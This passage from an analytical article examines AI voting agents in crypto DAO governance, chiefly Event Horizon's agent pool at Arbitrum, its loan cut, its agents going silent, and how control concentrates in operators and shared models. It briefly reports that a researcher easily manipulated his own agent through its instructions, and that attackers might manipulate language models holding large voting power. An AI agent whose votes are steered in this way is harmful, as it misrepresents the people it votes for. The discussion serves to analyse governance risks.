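Event Horizon is right if the agents' mistakes are independent. In that case, even agents that match their users only 62% of the time, as the Stanford students' agents did, would represent the group better than ten random members. In the last row, the agents make 50 mistakes in the same direction, which turns a vote of 520 to 480 into one of 470 to 530. Agents that run on the same model and read the same forum posts could easily make mistakes in the same direction.

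The 95% figure was also an assumption. Event Horizon planned to check accuracy by asking users after votes, and to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Under that second measure, a user who had forgotten about the agent would also count as satisfied. The project did not publish a comparison of its agents' votes with their users' own choices.

### L2BEAT objects to the switch

By May 2025 the pool was Arbitrum's 19th largest delegate, and nearly all its power came from the treasury. L2BEAT, which had supported the original loan, argued that the DAO had approved an experiment in getting more people to vote and had never approved one with AI agents. It called the agents a good approach but wanted voters to decide again. It offered them three options:

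- keep the 7 million ARB with the pool,
- cut the loan to 100,000 ARB, or
- end it and return all the tokens.

Event Horizon supported holding the vote and left the choice to the delegates. Several delegates complained that the options included no amount between 100,000 and 7 million, such as 500,000 or 1 million.

The most practical objection concerned quorum. Arbitrum was about to vote on lowering its constitutional quorum by about 21 million votes. Removing 7 million reliable votes would offset about a third of that reduction. One delegate who disliked AI voting therefore said he would leave the tokens where they were. Entropy, a firm that works for the DAO, favored a smaller loan but abstained because it wanted to wait a week, until the quorum vote was over.

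Others thought the project should lose the tokens for changing course without asking. FranklinDAO proposed dividing them among active delegates, with at most 500,000 each, which would also have addressed the quorum problem. SEEDGov, the consultancy that ran Arbitrum's pay program for delegates, asked who controlled the agents. It noted on the *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power* thread that 187 agents were active but only 18 individuals had voted in December.

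The pool's members also voted on its future, casting 189 votes for the cut to 100,000 ARB, 25 for no change, and 3 for ending the loan, with one abstention. So 87% chose to give up almost all of the pool's voting power. The agents may have been following their users' wishes, or the forum posts they had read, most of which supported the cut. Event Horizon's team had endorsed the proposal on the forum.

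The cut to 100,000 ARB received the most votes in the DAO's poll, with more than 3% of the votable supply voting, according to an update on the *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power* thread. The MSS sent 6.9 million ARB back to the treasury. The quorum reduction passed in July despite the loss.

### A larger plan meets the same doubts

While the DAO debated the loan, the project was drafting a broader plan. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* proposed training models to imitate Arbitrum's leading delegates, so that proposal writers could test a draft on 100 simulated delegates before publishing it. Agents would also debate one another, suggest how to measure a grant's success, and score funding applications.

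In the same plan, Event Horizon said its existing agents were too much alike. Instructions changed their reasoning only subtly, and the project thought that making the agents clearly distinct would require training the models further. It also planned to replace the pool's winner-take-all rule with software that could split the pool's votes in proportion to its members' choices.

The founder of x23.ai, which built AI tools for DAOs, supported Event Horizon's work but warned that it could "capture" Arbitrum's AI governance. He argued that if one provider received most of the tokens lent to AI agents, rivals would have no votes to experiment with. He preferred Optimism's approach of selecting several teams, including his own, to build AI delegates. Event Horizon replied that Arbitrum already relied on single companies for voting sites and delegate statistics, and that other teams were free to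 start their own programs.

Delegates on the *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* thread added that nobody knew yet how attackers might manipulate language models that hold large voting power. Hall easily manipulated his own agent, which suggests that this worry was reasonable. One group of delegates also questioned what small holders contribute if they leave everything to an agent. Much of a DAO's negotiation happens between people before a proposal reaches the forum, and an agent that only reads the forum takes no part in it.

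### The agents stop voting

The smaller loan did not reduce the number of votes in the pool at first. In December 2025 the pool voted on Arbitrum's new pay program for delegates, and Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program* records 173 votes for, 187 against and 11 abstentions. That total of 371 was up from 218 in the poll on the loan, even though each vote now directed about 270 ARB, down from 32,000. The amount of voting power evidently had little to do with how many agents voted.

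The agents in this poll also disagreed with each other and with the DAO. Half of them opposed the program, whereas only 15% of the voting power in Arbitrum's own poll did. The record doesn't include the agents' reasons. They may have represented their users well, because the program pays only large delegates and small holders would share the cost without receiving any money. Or the model may have responded negatively to something in the text.

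Splitting the pool's 100,000 ARB in proportion to its agents' votes would have given about 46,600 to "for", 50,400 to "against" and 3,000 to "abstain". Under winner-take-all, "against" would have received all 100,000 because it led by 14 agents.

Three months later, in March 2026, Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Automate the Consolidation of Idle Funds into the Treasury Management Portfolio* received only two votes, both in favor. The poll still succeeded because the pool's quorum was one vote. The next month, Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026) received no votes.

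These agents vote until someone stops them, so they would not have disappeared so quickly if users had lost interest one by one. Event Horizon more likely stopped running them, or part of the software failed. Either way, hundreds of separate voters depended on one service.

Shreves (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, writes that the community declined to renew the loan when its year ended in September 2025. The Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* (2026) shows a later end, with the wallet still holding the 100,000 ARB on March 31, 2026. The Foundation withdrew the delegation and returned the tokens to the treasury between April and June. By then the pool had stopped voting, so the withdrawal removed only unused voting power.

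Shreves concludes that a DAO paying for such projects should name human participation as the goal, because AI agents can raise the number of voters without adding any people. This goal would have caught the problem at Arbitrum, though it would also rule out the trial that Event Horizon wanted to run. A DAO could instead ask projects to report both the number of voters and the number of people, and to regularly have a sample of users vote for themselves before seeing what their agent chose.

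### NEAR's plan no longer mentions AI delegates

NEAR, another blockchain, had a more ambitious plan. According to Shreves, it began with AI assistants, continued with AI delegates and was to end with an AI chief executive. He considers NEAR's governance body, House of Stake, a credible experiment in introducing AI by stages, partly because NEAR funds it steadily by issuing new tokens equal to 0.5% of the supply each year.

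House of Stake's plan for April to December 2026 doesn't mention AI delegates. It limits the body to economic matters such as fees, new tokens and the treasury, and it tests a faster way of passing proposals, which was to go to a vote in December. AI delegates may return in a later season, but nobody at NEAR seems to have given them votes on the scale of Arbitrum's loan.

The plan also pauses a program for human delegates, for reasons relevant to AI delegates. A committee had vetted and endorsed 11 delegates, hoping that holders would lock up tokens and delegate to them. By March 23, 2026, 425 addresses had locked tokens, according to House of Stake.

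| What the 425 addresses did | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their votes | 286 | 67.3% |
| Delegated to an endorsed delegate | 56 | 13.2% |
| Delegated to someone else | 83 | 19.5% |

Only 5 of the 11 endorsed delegates received votes from more than one outside address. People mostly delegated to those they already knew, and they locked tokens when there was something to vote on, regardless of what the delegates did. An officially endorsed AI delegate would probably attract few votes, since it has no personal or business ties to token holders. But the two thirds who kept their votes might use a personal agent, which would save them the work of voting without requiring them to delegate to someone else.

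### The companies that made voting easier close

Event Horizon was one of several projects that tried to reduce the work of voting. Another, x23.ai, summarized proposals and tracked delegates across 29 DAOs. It closed on September 21, 2025, and its team said they wanted to work on products with clearer value and better finances. Shreves reports that Polkassembly, the main voting site for the Polkadot blockchain, stopped active development after voters there refused to keep funding it.

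The largest closure was Tally, whose site listed the delegates of Uniswap, ENS, Arbitrum and hundreds of other organizations. It announced in March 2026 that it would shut down. Its chief executive, Dennison Bertram, wrote that the company had expected thousands of decentralized projects with millions of active participants, and that they had not appeared. Tally concluded that nobody could yet build a venture-backed business on governance software. It had considered selling its own token but did not believe it could keep its promises to buyers.

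Shreves gives more weight to politics. Under Gary Gensler, who led the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission until January 2025, crypto projects feared lawsuits and invested in decentralized governance partly to protect themselves. They had less reason to do so once the Trump administration relaxed enforcement. Bertram's letter mentions the Gensler years only as one of the difficulties Tally had survived, though Shreves quotes him as saying Gensler and Biden "were just better for crypto."

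A simpler explanation is that free riding keeps small holders from funding software that might help them vote, just as it keeps them from voting. A holder who expects to gain a fraction of a cent from voting won't pay for a tool that makes it easier. DAOs have to pay instead, and each contract then needs its own proposal, campaign and vote.

Tally's exit left fewer companies running the sites where token holders vote. Agora, which merged with the voting site Boardroom in January 2025, now serves organizations that control more than $30 billion, according to Shreves, who warns that it could raise prices or favor certain features. Arbitrum considered rebuilding the software itself, but Tally questioned in its farewell whether that was a wise use of money. Whoever runs the remaining sites decides the order in which newcomers see delegates, and would also be well placed to offer everyone an AI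 agent.

Fortune reported in June 2026 that investors and founders had soured on DAOs more widely. It quoted Jake Brukhman of the venture firm CoinFund, who thinks experience has shown that governance mostly happens off the blockchain. Yahya, an investor at a16z, disagreed and expected new founders to reinvent DAOs.

GovGPT, an assistant that answers questions about Optimism's governance, is still available because its makers finished it with a single grant and earn their living from other work. Quack AI, also still running, reports more than 2 million holders of its "Governance Passport" across over 50 projects. That figure counts registrations, and Shreves doesn't say how many of these people or their agents vote.

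### Buterin and Hall

The Arbitrum trial did not show whether AI agents would spread voting power or concentrate it. In early 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued that they would spread it. In his view, the basic problem of DAOs is limited attention, since there are far more decisions than anyone has time to study. Delegation solves this by giving control to a small group, but leaves the people who delegated with no further say. A personal AI agent could learn its owner's views and vote on everything, consulting the owner only on important questions where it was unsure.

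If personal AI agents voted accurately for their holders, each holder would get the benefit of delegation and keep the vote. Suppose 1,000 holders with 100 tokens each delegate to Dan, and 400 of them disagree with him on a proposal. Dan still votes all 100,000 tokens his way. Accurate personal agents would instead vote 60,000 tokens with Dan and 40,000 against him.

Event Horizon tested only part of this idea. Its agents were personal, but the votes belonged to the treasury, the pool cast them as a block, and holders could not move them to another provider. In Buterin's version, people would use their own tokens, so there would be no block and no loan for a DAO to withdraw. Small holders would also have much less voting power, since their agents could vote only with their owners' few tokens.

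Andrew Hall is less optimistic. He fears that people would all turn to the same few AI systems, which would then have the influence that a few human advisers have now. Large investment funds own shares in thousands of companies that each hold a yearly meeting, and for decades they have struggled to give every vote attention. They responded by buying voting advice, nearly all of it from ISS and Glass Lewis. Each fund could still vote as it wished, but the advisers had power because so many funds followed the same recommendations to save time.

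In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using outside proxy advisers for its votes at U.S. companies and rely on an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ. This reduces the influence of ISS and Glass Lewis, which fits Buterin's hopes. But JPMorgan votes shares on behalf of millions of clients, and its system doesn't collect their views, so JPMorgan is still one large delegate with better software, and each owner doesn't have their own agent.

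The comparison with proxy advisers is limited because an adviser gives every client the same standard recommendation, while a personal agent is supposed to give each owner a different answer. Hall's worry therefore applies only to the extent that different people's agents vote alike for reasons other than their owners' views. He has shown that whoever writes an agent's instructions can change its votes, which is one way this could happen.

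### Counting control at three levels

The Nakamoto coefficient can describe this disagreement if one counts more than just addresses. For example, 150 holders might each have 1,000 tokens and a personal agent, with one company operating all the agents on the same language model.

The 150 agents are supposed to follow the views of 150 people, 76 of whom would form a majority. But one company operates all the agents and could control a majority by itself. It chooses the instructions that every agent receives, and it can freeze agents or switch them off, as Event Horizon could. The developer of the underlying model could also control a majority alone, because a change to that model reaches all 150 agents at once.

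The next table compares this with other arrangements. In the arrangements that use three models, 60 agents run on the first, 50 on the second and 40 on the third. In the last row, the holders have no agents and delegate to five people, who hold 50,000, 40,000, 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 votes.

| Arrangement | Holders | Operators or delegates | Model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, one model | 76 | 1 | 1 |
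| One operator, three models | 76 | 1 | 2 |
| Each holder runs their own agent, one model | 76 | 76 | 1 |
| Each holder runs their own agent, three models | 76 | 76 | 2 |
| Five human delegates, no AI | 76 | 2 | None |

A researcher with only blockchain data would see 150 addresses casting 1,000 votes each and report a coefficient of 76 in each of the first four rows. Voting power would look far more concentrated among the human delegates in the last row, though it is less concentrated there than under a single operator. Voting-bloc entropy might do better because it would account for agents that always vote together, but it would not show whether they did so because of their owners, the operator or the model.

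The ones in the table also stand for different kinds of control. An operator who decided to cheat could cast all 150,000 votes until the holders noticed and withdrew their permission. A model developer has much less direct influence. If the agents follow their owners 90% of the time, the model's leanings can affect only the other 10% of votes. That would not change most DAO votes, which pass by wide margins, but it could reverse close ones. The developer may not know the model has these leanings.

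The concentration of agents under one operator is both the most dangerous kind and the easiest to remove. If holders ran their own agents or could move them freely between companies, no operator could switch off half the voters at once. Event Horizon's users had no such choice, because the votes came with the service. Most people would probably still choose a ready-made agent over one they have to set up, for the same reason they don't vote now.

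### When different models share mistakes

Using several models helps only if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose three companies' models each run a third of a DAO's agents, and each model misjudges 10% of proposals. If their mistakes are independent, two or more of them are wrong together on

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of proposals. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is 10%, and the DAO gains nothing from having three models.

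Evidence from other fields suggests that the truth lies between the two. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on standard tests and a résumé-screening task. On one test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also shared many errors when different companies had built them.

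These were mostly questions with known answers, so the 60% can't be applied to votes on grants or fees. The one-sided advice that AI models gave in Japan's 2026 election is a closer comparison, since it came from the sources the models could read. Agents in a DAO would share an even narrower source, because nearly all public information about a proposal is in one forum thread, where the proposer writes the first post.

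Event Horizon's agents give some idea of how alike agents on one platform can be.

| Question | Agents on the larger side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower Arbitrum's constitutional quorum | 178 of 191 | 93% |
| Cut the pool's own loan to 100,000 ARB | 189 of 218 | 87% |
| Renew a grants program | 79 of 96 | 82% |
| Pay delegates for voting | 187 of 371 | 50% |

High agreement alone doesn't show that the model decided the votes, since people in DAOs agree just as often. In the binding vote on the quorum, 97% of the votes for or against were in favor. The vote on the grants program is more informative because its summary includes reasons. Almost all supporters said the program would strengthen the community and eventually the token, while opponents wanted quicker returns. These reasons are consistent with users giving their agents a few short answers about their priorities and the model filling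 in the rest. Users seem to have told their agents how to vote in only a handful of the 96 cases.

Longer conversations with users might make agents more distinct, which Event Horizon hoped to achieve with further training. Developers have less control over the errors that accurate models share. Holders will want the most accurate model for their agents, but Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models were the ones whose mistakes overlapped, even across companies.
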